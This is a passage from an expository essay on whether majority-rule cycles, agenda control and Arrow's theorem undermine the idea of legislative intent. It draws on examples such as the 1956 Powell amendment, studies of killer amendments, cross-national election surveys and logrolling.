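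Real legislatures vary in how far they enforce this kind of separation. The US House requires amendments to address the bill's subject, while the Senate often does not.

William Riker, who had done much to bring social choice theory into political science, replied in 1980 that legislatures also choose their rules by vote. Members who lose under a rule have a reason to change it. In the school example, the two members who want to change both figures are a majority, so they could vote to suspend the rule. Instability would then reappear as a dispute about procedure. However, in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker counted institutions, along with culture and ideology, among the constraints that make politics less unpredictable than the theory of majority rule suggests.

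His reply is strongest where a majority can change a rule for one bill, as the House does when it votes on a special rule. It is weaker for rules that govern many bills, because a member who loses because of such a rule today may need it next month. The Senate has kept a cloture rule in some form since 1917, although it has frustrated many majorities.

Knowing that an outcome is stable gives a court only limited help in finding legislative intent. In the example, a court can say with confidence why the bill came out at 4 and 5, and can expect it to stay there, but it cannot say that a majority preferred that bill to every alternative. The members' acceptance of the procedure is a good reason to treat the statute as binding, but people can accept a procedure without sharing any aim that its results serve.

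### Gatekeeping by the majority party

The setter can also keep bills from reaching a vote. Suppose the median member of a chamber wants 5 on some issue, the median member of the majority party wants 7, and the law is now at 6. If a bill reached an open floor, the chamber would move the law to 5. Most of the majority party would rather leave it at 6, so its leaders do not schedule the bill. They will likewise block a bill whenever the law is between 5 and 9, even though most of the chamber would like to change it.

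In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins (2005) argue that the majority party in the US House has acted as a cartel since 1890, when Speaker Thomas Reed's new rules strengthened the majority's control of business. The party controls the agenda at nearly every stage, they argue, and uses that control to keep bills it dislikes off the floor. McCubbins, who co-wrote this leading account of how far agenda control shapes what Congress does, also defends legislative intent against social choice theory in work with Lupia.

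Their main test uses roll rates. A party is "rolled" when most of its members vote against a bill and it passes anyway, and its roll rate is the share of votes on whether to pass a bill in which this happens. If the majority party controls the agenda, its roll rate should be close to zero, while the minority, which cannot keep bills from the floor, should be rolled much more often. The House majority is very rarely rolled.

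Other political scientists give parties a smaller role and can explain some of this without gatekeeping. The chamber's median member usually belongs to the majority party, so a bill that pleases that member will often please most of the party too. Roll rates also cover only the bills that come to a vote, so they leave out any that gatekeeping blocks. In the House, 218 members can get around their leaders by signing a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor. They seldom do, perhaps because few members of the majority want to defy their leaders in public.

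Blocked bills matter to courts because judges sometimes treat a legislature's failure to change a law as a sign of approval. If the majority party's leaders kept the change from coming to a vote, that failure shows what most of their party wanted but very little about what the chamber as a whole wanted.

Other evidence also suggests that procedural office brings influence. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who found that committee chairs have a disproportionate effect on policy, and Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with power over procedure. The evidence from American state legislatures is less consistent. Shor and Kistner followed changes within individual states and found that as the parties grew further apart, majority parties passed bills they favoured more often but were also rolled more often. The pattern differed between Democratic and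 Republican majorities. If polarisation simply gave majority parties more control over the agenda, they should have been rolled less.

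## The argument that Congress is a "they", not an "it"

Kenneth Shepsle turned these results against legislative intent in his 1992 article *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, which called the phrase "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". His side has done well since. Flanagan, in *Collective Mental Action* (2025), describes doubt about the legislature as a single author as the dominant view among legal philosophers and political scientists. Shepsle's argument runs roughly as follows:

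1. Only individuals have intentions.
2. If a legislature has an intent, it must therefore be built from the intentions of its members.
3. Majority rule cannot guarantee a coherent result when it combines members' views.
4. What a legislature enacts therefore depends on its procedure, such as the order of votes, as well as on what its members want.
5. So a statute expresses no intent of the legislature as a body, and "legislative intent" contradicts itself.

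The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had made a parallel claim three years earlier in *The Economics of Politics and the Understanding of Public Law* (1989). He called the outcomes of collective decisions "probably meaningless", because nobody can rule out that the procedure alone produced them. This version needs no theory of what groups are, but being unable to rule out that explanation doesn't make it probable. To show that it is probable, one needs evidence of how often procedure overrides what members want.

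### Whether a group can intend anything

If only individuals can have intentions, a legislature has no intent even when its members agree on every detail of a bill, and voting theory adds nothing to the argument. Few people accept that, as MacCallum noticed in 1966. A review in the online journal Jotwell points out that people regularly attribute goals to universities and companies without asking whether every member shares them. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* dismisses the objection as "cheap intent skepticism", arguing that groups plainly make decisions and that looking for their intent means looking for what those decisions mean. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, go further and treat the legislature as an agent with its own point of view.

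Shepsle could answer that a company usually has someone with authority to speak for it, while no member of Congress can speak for the rest. This is a philosophical dispute that Arrow's theorem cannot settle. The theorem matters only for the milder claim that a group can have an intent, but it must be made out of its members' intentions.

Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, accepts that condition and thinks legislatures can meet it. On his account, a legislature intends whatever a large enough share of its members intend, and a majority may be enough. His example is Australia's Migration Act, which described one of its subdivisions as an exhaustive statement of the right to a fair hearing "in relation to the matters it deals with". In *Saeed*, the High Court of Australia found that the subdivision was not exhaustive, partly because of how it fitted with another section.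 Parliament then amended that section. The minister explained that the act's own fairness requirements would now apply to all visa applications, and a majority then voted for the amendment, so on Tan's account the minister's explanation gives Parliament's intent.

Many of those members may never have read the section. Tan replies that they can defer to their party's experts. That is plausible in Australia and Britain, where parties are fairly disciplined, but Congress is a harder case. *Statutory Interpretation and the Intentional(ist) Stance* quotes Eskridge, Frickey and Garrett, who observe that any intent of Congress must be a coincidence of at least two collective intents, one in each chamber.

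Tan also considers whether an accurate count of members' intentions would amount to an intent of the group. Even if most lecturers in a law school prefer black to other colours, nobody would say that the law school does. He answers that groups much looser than a legislature can mean something together, as when a spontaneous protest sends a message. Shepsle and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised another objection, that a yes vote may reflect a member's tastes, a considered judgement or a guess about what constituents want. But these are differences of motive, and the councillor who voted to please his brother-in-law could still have understood "vehicles" as his colleagues did.

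### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Shepsle wrote, correctly, that a majority-rule process cannot be guaranteed to yield coherent choices. Lupia and McCubbins accept this, but reply that the lack of a guarantee does not show that Congress has no intent. They also argue that Arrow's theorem rules out very little, writing that it allows all his conditions to hold together for every combination of members' rankings except one. If so, the theorem would be of little use to intent sceptics, because in a chamber of 100 members who strictly rank three options, the number of possible combinations has 78 digits.

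The claim is mistaken because the independence condition links the combinations. If the group ranks C above A in one combination, it must do so in every other combination where each member's preference between those two is unchanged. Removing one combination leaves most of these links in place.

Dasgupta (1999), in *On the Size of Minimum Super Arrovian Domains*, sets out a small example, first found by Fishburn and Kelly, that makes this visible. Two members, here called Fay and Gil, rank three options. Each has six possible strict rankings, which makes 36 combinations. These six are already enough to produce a dictator:

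| Fay's ranking | Gil's ranking | Both prefer | Either Fay gets | or Gil gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | B, A, C | B to A | C above A | B above C |
| B, C, A | A, B, C | B to C | B above A | A above C |
| B, A, C | A, C, B | A to C | B above C | A above B |
| A, B, C | C, A, B | A to B | A above C | C above B |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | C to B | A above B | C above A |
| C, A, B | B, C, A | C to A | C above B | B above A |

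In the first row both members prefer B to A, so the Pareto condition puts B above A. The group must then rank C above A, as Fay wants, or B above C, as Gil wants. Otherwise A would rank at least as high as C, and C at least as high as B, so A would rank at least as high as B.

Suppose Fay gets C above A in the first row. By independence, she gets it whenever she prefers C to A and Gil prefers A to C. They disagree in that way in the second row, so Gil cannot get A above C there, and Fay must get B above A. Gil therefore loses in the third row too, and in each row after it, until Fay has won every possible disagreement. If Fay loses in the first row, Gil gets B above C, and by the same reasoning, working from the bottom row up, he is the dictator.

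Dasgupta shows that any larger set containing these six combinations also forces a dictator. Swapping Fay's and Gil's rankings in every row gives another six combinations with the same property, none of which appears in the first six. Removing any one of the 36 combinations leaves at least one of these two sets intact, so no rule for the remaining 35 can meet all the conditions. With three members, 19 of the 216 combinations are enough to force a dictator.

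Lupia and McCubbins can give up this claim and keep most of their argument. With three members who strictly rank three options, majority rule breaks Arrow's conditions only when it produces a cycle, which happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings. A court dealing with a particular statute needs to know whether the members' rankings produced a cycle in a much larger legislature, and the theorem cannot be used to determine this.

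### Stability from cost and uncertainty

Lupia and McCubbins's second reply is that models of endless cycling leave out the effort of changing a law. Drafting a proposal, explaining it and persuading busy colleagues all take attention and energy, which are limited. Riker had objected that rules cannot explain stability because members choose the rules, but members do not choose these limits.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal, the three members who were dividing $90 million among their districts, start with $30 million each. Any two of them could take everything and gain $15 million apiece. But if pushing through a change takes each supporter effort worth $16 million, no pair can share the money so that both come out ahead, and the equal division stands.

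Uncertainty can also eliminate a voting cycle. Lupia and McCubbins take three legislators whose preferences form a cycle and suppose that none of them is sure what one of the options would do. If all three are cautious enough to rank that option last, one of the other two beats each alternative in a majority vote.

They conclude that members who leave a law alone share at least some intent, since they all agree a change is not worth the trouble. But that intent is about whether to reopen the law, and a judge wants to know what the law was meant to do. If the cost of change rises to $50 million, every division of the money becomes stable, including one that gives Ann's district all $90 million. Ben and Cal could gain only $45 million each by overturning it, so they put up with it. It would be odd to say they share the aim of giving all the money to Ann's district.

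A judge can still draw a smaller inference about bills that pass. If changing the law is difficult, the people who changed it presumably thought the old law was much worse than the new one, so the judge can reasonably ask what was so wrong with it.

### From procedure to self-contradiction

Shepsle's best-supported premise is that outcomes depend on procedure, and it holds even without voting cycles. In Romer and Rosenthal's model of a take-it-or-leave-it offer, members whose preferences fit on a single line can end up with spending of 8 when a majority would have preferred 5.

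But the same is true of nearly every body that votes. Tan points out that elections and courts also combine individual votes, so anyone who dismisses legislative intent on mathematical grounds should be equally doubtful about the will of the voters or the decision of a court. Arrow thought failure to meet his criteria was a legitimate criticism of a voting procedure, but added that, because the failure is universal, "it does not serve as a sharp distinction". Collazo applies the point to judges, arguing that appellate courts can reach majority opinions only by bargaining over how strongly each judge feels.

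The comparison with courts is inexact because judges in a majority usually sign an opinion that gives their reasons, whereas members of Congress vote on a text and need not agree on any reasons. That difference may justify more doubt about the intent of legislatures, but it is unrelated to voting cycles.

Dependence on procedure also does not make legislative intent self-contradictory. A coherent majority is not guaranteed, but unlike a square circle, it is possible. When nearly all members want the same thing from a bill, voting cycles and agenda control need not prevent an observer from saying so. The phrase "legislative intent" would be a contradiction only if groups could never have intentions, and Shepsle would not need Arrow's theorem to argue that.

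### Preferences and intentions

Another reply is that cycles occur but do not matter, because preferences are not intentions. Preferring one thing to another means ranking them, while intending something means settling on it and setting about doing it. Someone may prefer staying in bed on Monday to doing anything else and still intend to go to work.

In the invented chamber, 65 of the 100 members preferred no school aid to aid for public schools only. If the chamber nevertheless enacted aid for public schools only, it intended to enact that scheme, even if it would have chosen differently under another agenda. The decision to adopt the scheme is still coherent, because the cycle concerns only how the chamber ranks the scheme against the alternatives.

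This removes Arrow's theorem as a general objection to legislative intent, because the theorem is about rankings and an intent need not be a ranking. It helps a judge less in a hard case, because most sceptics already grant an intent to pass the text, and that intent does not settle whether the money may pay for a bus that also carries church-school pupils. Intent can settle that question only if the members had something further in mind, or if the legislature has an intent that does not depend on what they had in mind.

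Counting intentions instead of preferences can also go wrong. Suppose three members vote for a grant of unspecified size. One intends it to pay for buses and textbooks, at a cost of $15 million. Another intends it to pay only for buses and the third only for textbooks, and both intend it to cost no more than $10 million. Two of the three therefore intend the grant to cover buses, two intend it to cover textbooks, and two intend it to cost no more than $10 million. Each member's plan is possible, but the three intentions found by Tan's majority test cannot all be carried out.

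### What the legislature would have decided

Defenders of the distinction between preferences and intentions have to concede that Arrow's theorem damages the counterfactual test, a popular way of finding legislative intent. In this test, which includes Posner's "imaginative reconstruction", a judge asks what the legislature would have decided if it had faced the case. A legislature that never considered a question formed no intention about it, so the judge has to predict a vote from members' preferences, which can produce a voting cycle.

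Suppose nobody in the school-aid chamber thought about buses. There are three possible rules: the grant may pay for buses for public-school pupils only, for buses open to all pupils, or for no buses. Suppose also that members would have divided over these as they did over the main schemes, with 35 ranking them in the order just given, 33 preferring all pupils, then no buses, then public-school pupils only, and 32 preferring no buses, then public-school pupils only, then all pupils. The result depends on which two rules meet first:

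| First vote | Winner then faces | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Public-school pupils only against all pupils | No buses | No buses |
| All pupils against no buses | Public-school pupils only | Public-school pupils only |
| Public-school pupils only against no buses | All pupils | All pupils |

Whichever rule enters last wins. A judge who says that the chamber "would have" allowed buses for all pupils has therefore assumed an agenda, perhaps without noticing, and has also assumed that members vote sincerely. If members instead look ahead, the first agenda ends with buses for all pupils. They can see that if buses for public-school pupils only won the first round, the final result would be no buses, and 68 of them prefer buses for all.

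One repair is to keep the real rules and agenda setter in the hypothetical. The judge then asks what would have passed if the committee chair who wrote the bill had thought of buses. This can give a definite answer, but it may reflect the chair's preferences more than those of the chamber.

Another approach is to compare only the two readings that the parties put forward, since two options cannot form a cycle. If one side argues for buses for public-school pupils only and the other for all pupils, the narrower reading wins 67–33. But if the choice is between buses for all pupils and no buses, the wider reading wins 68–32, so the judge's account of what the chamber wanted depends on which readings the litigants propose. A third approach is to ask which rule best fits the scheme the legislature adopted, instead of predicting votes. That avoids the cycle, but it is closer to purposivism than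 to reconstructing what legislators would have done.

The test is safer when the options lie on a single line and members can freely amend the bill, because the median member's favourite then wins. How much Arrow's theorem undermines the test therefore depends on how many unforeseen questions meet these conditions.

### Three conclusions that need different premises

Intent sceptics often shift between claiming that legislative intent does not exist, that nobody can discover it, and that it would have no authority anyway. Radin made the last two claims together when he called legislative intent "undiscoverable in fact, irrelevant if it were discovered". Collins and Tan distinguish denying that intent exists from doubting that it can be discovered, and treat its relevance to interpretation as a further question.

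A sceptic who claims that no intent exists must show either that groups cannot have intentions, or that a group's intent must come from its members and the members of this legislature had nothing suitable to combine. A majority cycle shows that they had nothing suitable to combine only if intent means the top of the majority's ranking. Radin's point that most members never thought about the disputed case is better support for that claim and needs no mathematics. A majority of the High Court of Australia took the strongest position, calling a collective mental state of the legislature "a fiction which serves no useful purpose", as Tan recounts.

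The claim that legislative intent exists but nobody can know it assumes that votes are poor evidence of what members want, and that other evidence, such as speeches and committee reports, is no better. It requires no premise about groups. Agenda control and strategic voting support the first assumption well. In the example from Ali and colleagues, one voter helped to replace her favourite policy with the one she liked least. The second assumption is an empirical matter, and Arrow's and McKelvey's results have no bearing on it.

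This more modest doubt is also the most widely held. Manning (2015) argues that legal realists, pragmatists and followers of Dworkin all assume that a judge in a hard case has little hope of finding out how Congress resolved the disputed issue. Textualists share this assumption, so it cannot by itself be a reason to prefer textualism.

Sceptics could still claim that legislative intent lacks democratic authority even if a judge could read every member's mind. That claim needs a premise about why laws bind people, and sceptics have offered two, which lead toward different conclusions. The first is that an outcome shaped by agenda control does not represent the majority's will. Riker and Weingast made a similar argument from social choice theory for stricter judicial review of legislation. Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* objects that whether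 a majority's choice is stable has no consistent connection with whether it is constitutional. The premise also creates a problem for textualists. The agenda setter shaped the statute's words as well as any intent behind them, so if agenda control deprives the intent of authority, it threatens the authority of the text too.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a premise that does favour the text. He argues that citizens are bound by statutes because they owe respect to the legislature and its procedures, "not because they owe it to the majority as such". The text went through those procedures, but the hopes of the members who voted for it did not. Someone who takes this view can ignore voting cycles, but has to explain why those particular procedures deserve respect. In the United States, pointing to the Constitution is not enough because, as Flanagan notes, it leaves each chamber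 to make its own rules and does not settle who controls the agenda.

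## The search for cycles in real legislatures

How much majority cycles matter to a court depends partly on how often they occur in real legislatures. Political scientists have looked for cycles since the 1950s and still disagree about most of the proposed examples. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, compared the search to hunting for the Loch Ness monster, because sightings are rare and some are suspect.

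Cycles are hard to see because a legislature seldom votes on every pair of options. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, the political theorist Gerry Mackie (2006) describes the simplest case, in which a chamber chooses A over B, then C over A, and adopts C without learning that B would have beaten it. Mackie points out that legislatures do not normally hold the vote between B and C. More pairs go untested as the number of options grows. Five versions of a bill make ten pairs, but a knockout among them takes only four votes.

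Members who anticipate later votes sometimes vote against the option they prefer, so even the votes that do take place may also be poor evidence of preferences. Anyone who claims to have found a cycle has therefore inferred some of the preferences from other evidence, such as party, constituency, speeches or private polls.

Several disputed cases from Congress have the same form. A member offers an amendment to a bill, the House votes on the amendment, and it then votes on whether to pass the bill. If the House adopts the amendment, it never chooses between the original bill and no bill. A member's two votes, if sincere, reveal that missing preference only some of the time:

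| Vote on amendment | Vote on amended bill | What the votes reveal | Original bill or no bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Amended bill ranked first | Unknown |
| Yes | No | No bill, then amended, then original | No bill |
| No | Yes | Original, then amended, then no bill | Original bill |
| No | No | Amended bill ranked last | Unknown |

### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the House considered a bill to help states pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed to deny the money to any state that failed to comply with the Supreme Court's decisions. Two years earlier, the Court had ruled against racial segregation in schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The House adopted Powell's amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*), then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the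 Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) presents the two results together.

William Riker explained the defeat by dividing the House into three groups. As Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) summarises him, Republicans opposed federal aid but supported integration, while northern Democrats wanted the amended bill and would settle for the original. For a cycle, southern Democrats had to want the money but prefer no bill to one that required integration:

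| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

Any two of these groups could outvote the third. Republicans and northern Democrats preferred the amended bill to the original, northern and southern Democrats preferred the original to no bill, and Republicans and southern Democrats preferred no bill to the amended one.

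The House held the first and third of those votes but not the second. Riker's cycle therefore depends heavily on southern members who voted no twice, and the table of voting patterns shows that a member who voted this way may or may not have wanted the original bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins note that Krehbiel and Rivers in 1990, Gilmour in 2001 and Mackie in 2003 all questioned whether most southern Democrats had supported the original bill. If too few of them did, majorities would have preferred passing nothing to passing either version, and Powell's amendment made no difference to the result.

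It is also unclear why some members voted for the amendment and then against the bill. They may have sincerely preferred the amended version to the original, or they may have added a provision they disliked to turn southern Democrats against the bill. If just 17 of the amendment's 225 supporters really preferred the original bill, and the amendment's opponents voted sincerely, then a majority of those voting preferred the original. In that case, if the original would also have beaten no bill, it was a Condorcet winner that lost through strategic voting, and there was no cycle.

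Mackie (2003) reports in *Assuming irrational actors* that Riker first offered two alternative explanations, a natural cycle or strategic voting by opponents of school aid, and that in his second version he dropped the natural cycle, changed his account of the strategic voting and revised his estimates of members' preferences.

For that version to hold, Riker had to explain why members who wanted both school aid and desegregation did not vote against the amendment to save the bill. By voting for it, they ended up with no bill, their last choice. Riker argued that their constituents would not have tolerated a vote against desegregation. Finocchiaro and Jenkins generalize this, arguing that when an issue is prominent and easy to understand, a member may be unable to explain a tactical vote and so votes sincerely, even knowing that the bill will fail.

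Mackie replies that the same issues came to a vote in 1957, and that the legislators who had not voted strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did so this time. He thinks this refutes Riker's second interpretation. The 1957 vote does show that constituents did not make strategic voting impossible. But these members had just seen one school bill fail, and they may have found a strategic vote easier to defend after that.

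Better evidence on the missing comparison comes from whip counts. Evans's *Whip Counts* describes these as informal polls in which party leaders ask members where they stand, usually days or hours before a decision, and record them as yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no or no. Leaders almost never publish the results at the time. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found the count for the 1956 bill, and that it listed enough southern Democrats as yes or leaning yes that the unamended bill would have passed easily. Evans and colleagues concluded that Riker was right about the cycle and that the amendment killed the bill.

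The count supports the second conclusion better than the first. It is good evidence that a majority would have voted for the original bill over no bill, although members may promise their leaders support and then vote the other way. Riker's cycle requires that most of the Republican votes for Powell's amendment were sincere. The count cannot establish whether they were, and the archive's records for that period cover only Democrats.

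Reducing the choice to three options also simplifies what the House did that day. Members rejected, 168–250, a proposal to distribute the aid according to the federal taxes collected in each state (Voteview, Vote 121). They also rejected, 158–262, a motion to substitute the Eisenhower administration's programme (Voteview, Vote 123). If most of the 158 who supported that motion voted sincerely, many of them wanted some federal aid, and "Republicans opposed aid" is too crude a description of one side of the supposed cycle.

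### Killer amendments and the laws that pass

Political scientists call an amendment a killer if adding it causes the defeat of a bill that would otherwise have passed. If legislators vote sincerely, a killer amendment implies a cycle in which majorities prefer the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched every recorded House vote from 1953 to 2004 for killer amendments.

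They found 134 measures that the House defeated on final passage, 26 of which had earlier been amended by recorded vote. They then used NOMINATE, a method that places members on a map according to their voting records, to check whether the amendment and the final bill had divided the House along different lines. Eight cases remained plausible. After reading accounts from the time, they judged that at most five of the amendments, including Powell's, had probably caused their bills' defeat.

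One possible cycle involves a 1983 bill to fund the Treasury and the Postal Service. The House added a ban on using federal health benefits to pay for abortions, except to save the mother's life. Republicans opposed the bill with or without the ban, and liberal Democrats withdrew their support because of it. Another possible cycle involves a 1974 sugar bill, which lost Republican votes after members added protections for field workers. The House did not vote on the original bill in either case, so both examples depend on judgements about how it would have voted.

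Another weakness of the method is that NOMINATE assumes sincere voting, while the theory being tested predicts that some members will vote strategically. Finocchiaro and Jenkins therefore treat a poor fit on the amendment vote as a possible sign of strategic voting, but a poor fit can have other causes. They also acknowledge that a killer amendment can succeed without a cycle if members at both extremes support it, one side sincerely and the other strategically, though they cite earlier work that found little evidence that this happens often.

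In an earlier paper, *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, Jenkins and Michael Munger (2003) asked why killer amendments ever succeed when their opponents should be able to defeat them by voting strategically. They examined two cases from the years after the Civil War. One, concerning money for the College of William and Mary, is unusual because the House voted on the original bill two months after a race-related amendment had killed it. That vote supplied the comparison that is missing for Powell.

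Five likely killer amendments in half a century is a small number, but a search limited to defeated bills cannot find cycles behind statutes. Suppose the House adopts an amendment and then passes the amended bill. If members voted sincerely, a majority preferred the amended bill to both the original bill and the status quo, so it is the Condorcet winner among the three. This gives a judge some reassurance that no cycle lies behind a simple bill with one serious amendment.

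A cycle can still go undetected when a statute is passed after several amendments. The chamber might prefer a second version to the original, a third version to the second, and the third version to no bill. The third version then becomes law even though the chamber never voted between it and the original, which might have won.

Strategic voting can also hide a cycle. Suppose Riker's three rankings were correct and 17 northern Democrats had voted against Powell's amendment to save the bill. The amendment would have failed 208–209, and the original bill would probably have passed. A court might later have had to decide whether officials could withhold money from a state that defied *Brown*. It would have seen that the House considered and rejected such a condition, and might have inferred that most members opposed it. In fact, most would have favored the condition, but some of them would have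 voted against it only to get the schools built. A rejected amendment is therefore weak evidence of what a majority wanted when members had reason to think that adopting it would defeat the bill.

### Other alleged cycles

Riker began his search with an enacted law. In 1958, as Harrison-Trainor notes, he argued that amendments to the Agricultural Appropriation Act of 1953 had formed a cycle in the House. A cycle could most easily lie behind an enacted text when several amendments compete, but the researcher must then infer more of the comparisons between them.

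Most of the other cases depend on similar reconstructions. *An empirical example of the Condorcet paradox of voting* (Kurrild-Klitsgaard, 2001) lists Riker's account of the DePew amendment in the US Senate in 1911. Riker worked out each faction's preferences, as he had for the Powell amendment. The paper also lists John Blydenburgh's finding of two cycles in the House, over tax legislation in 1932 and 1938.

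Cycles are easier to look for in parliaments with disciplined parties, because one ranking for each party can stand in for the rankings of all its members. In 1978, Bjurulf and Niemi reported cycles in the Swedish parliament. Lewin suggested that the Swedish parties' collective preferences were cyclical before the Social Democrats and the Agrarians made a deal in 1933, but Kurrild-Klitsgaard describes this as a hypothesis. Stensholt found a cycle in a 1992 Norwegian parliamentary decision about an airport. In the Netherlands, Vergunst identified a likely cycle in a 1995 decision on the Borssele nuclear power station, and Van Dam reportedly found another in a case from 1996. Treating a party as one voter can be misleading, though, because its public position may already be a bargaining move or a compromise among members who disagree.

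Researchers selected these cases because they looked promising, so they cannot establish how common cycles are. Lagerspetz's study of ten presidential elections by the Finnish electoral college comes closer. He found two cycles, possibly three. The sample is small, and an electoral college chooses a person rather than a legal text, but its members belong to parties and bargain much as legislators do.

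Mackie rejects all of these cases. In a later version of his paper, Mackie (2009) calls cycles in actual legislatures "empirically undemonstrated" and cites about 180 pages of his book *Democracy Defended* that re-examine the evidence. *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009), a review of three books on Riker's legacy, describes Mackie as Riker's declared enemy. His verdict is fair if demonstrating a cycle requires direct evidence for all three majorities, which the published cases rarely have, but the cycles may still have existed. For the Powell amendment, the whip count makes one disputed majority much more credible than it was when Riker wrote.

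Mackie also argues that any cycles in legislatures would probably be among moderate options, so the outcome would never be far from the centre of opinion. He relies on estimates by Bianco and colleagues of the "uncovered set", the set of policies that no other policy covers. In their work on Congress, this set was fairly central and predicted recent outcomes adequately. But Mackie accepts that the set can be larger in a polarised two-party legislature, and that it can include almost every division of money when members are only dividing money. Even a small cycle near the centre could matter in court, because a lawsuit by parents may depend entirely on a minor question of policy, such as whether a school grant pays for buses.

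### What elections reveal about legislatures

Researchers know much more about voters than about legislators. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys conducted after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The surveys asked people to rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. They turned the ratings of 424,413 respondents into rankings, with any unrated party last, and calculated who would win each head-to-head vote.

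None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. To test whether chance had affected these results, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the samples produced a cycle. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for groups of voters it had under-represented. Alejandro Toledo then beat every rival in 96.7% of the samples, and no sample contained a cycle.

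Barbaro and Kurella found only four elections with a cycle among the options that a Condorcet winner beat. This fits earlier work by Feld and Grofman on 36 elections in which voters ranked the candidates. Grofman reports that all 36 had a Condorcet winner, although about a third had minor inconsistencies among the candidates below the winner.

Barbaro and Kurella cite likely cycles among voters in the Danish election of 1994 and the American election of 2016. They could not test most US presidential elections with their own data because those surveys asked about only two candidates. They also report that Desai and Kalandrakis, in a study of 196 parliamentary elections, usually found no party that strictly beat all the others, though every election had at least one party that no other could beat. An election can lack a single clear winner without having a cycle.

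In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed the evidence and concluded that the practical importance of Condorcet's paradox was still unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella explain that this was largely because reliable data were scarce. Their study settles much of the question for voters choosing among national parties, but much less of it for legislators choosing among amendments, because the options reach legislators differently.

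Voters usually rank long-established parties that differ along a few familiar dimensions, often just left and right, so their preferences tend to be close enough to single-peaked to prevent cycles. In a legislature, however, an opponent of a bill can write a new amendment to split the majority behind it. Riker used the term "heresthetics" for this kind of manoeuvre, in which a politician who is losing on one issue introduces another that divides the winners. Whatever Powell intended, his amendment divided the supporters of school aid by adding the issue of segregation. Representatives may therefore have cyclical preferences over the versions of a particular bill even if the voters who elected them never have cyclical preferences over parties.

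Mackie notes that a legislature has fewer and less varied ideal points than the electorate, so its uncovered set is likely to be larger. A voter rating a party judges a whole package of policies, while a legislator may have to decide whether a single subsidy should carry a particular condition.

### Whether agenda control hides the cycles

Intent sceptics can reply that researchers observe few cycles in legislatures because leaders prevent the votes that would reveal them. If the majority party expects an amendment to break up its coalition, it can bar the amendment or delay the bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge that leaders may also respond to such a threat by keeping the bill off the floor or offering the amendment's sponsor something in return for dropping it. None of these manoeuvres would produce a roll call for researchers to count. The rules that create Shepsle's structure-induced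 equilibrium could also prevent votes that would reveal a cycle.

The history of the House gives this reply some support. Reforms in the early 1970s made it easier to demand recorded votes on amendments. The number of those votes rose sharply, peaked in 1977–78, and later fell as the majority party used restrictive rules more often. Finocchiaro and Jenkins found likely killer amendments only from before the mid-1980s, and they suggest treating such amendments as failures of agenda control by the majority's leaders.

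But another explanation fits the same dates. Grofman argues that a two-party system pushes disagreement in a legislature onto a single dimension, which makes cycles less likely. If the parties became more united and further apart, leaders would have had fewer cycles to hide. The two explanations are hard to tell apart using House roll calls, because restrictive rules and more partisan voting arrived together. Even in the 1970s, when members had many more chances to force recorded votes, researchers found only a handful of possible cycles.

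The claim that leaders hide cycles cannot be refuted if every missing cycle counts as proof of skilful concealment. It can be tested where leaders have less control. Finocchiaro and Jenkins recommend the US Senate, where members can more easily offer amendments of their choice. Whip counts could also help, since leaders sometimes ask members about a proposal before anyone has amended it. Evans's archive contains more than 650 whip counts, with almost 150,000 individual positions. However, a typical count covers only one decision, so researchers would usually need several to recover a member's full ranking of the alternatives.

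If agenda control keeps cycles hidden, the sceptic's objection rests mainly on agenda control, which can distort a law even without a cycle. A judge often cannot find out whether a majority would have preferred a version that nobody voted on. But the special rule for a House bill is public and shows which amendments members were allowed to offer. If the rule barred an amendment on the point in dispute, the vote to pass the bill is poor evidence that most members preferred the bill's provision to the barred amendment.

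## Logrolling, riders and omnibus bills

Vote trading gives a reason to expect majority cycles behind laws that passed, where a search limited to defeated bills cannot find them. In a logroll, members support each other's provisions so that provisions pass that would fail alone. Suppose three members, Dee, Eli and Fran, are considering two projects. X is a harbour in Dee's district, Y is a hospital in Eli's, and all three districts share the costs. The figures show what each member gains or loses compared with doing nothing:

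| | Dee | Eli | Fran | Total | Vote against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Y alone | −2 | +5 | −2 | +1 | Fails 1–2 |
| X and Y together | +3 | +3 | −4 | +2 | Passes 2–1 |

Dee and Eli vote for the package, so it beats doing nothing. Doing nothing beats X, because Eli and Fran don't want to pay for a harbour. But X beats the package, which completes a cycle, because Dee doesn't want to pay for the hospital and Fran would rather pay for one project than two.

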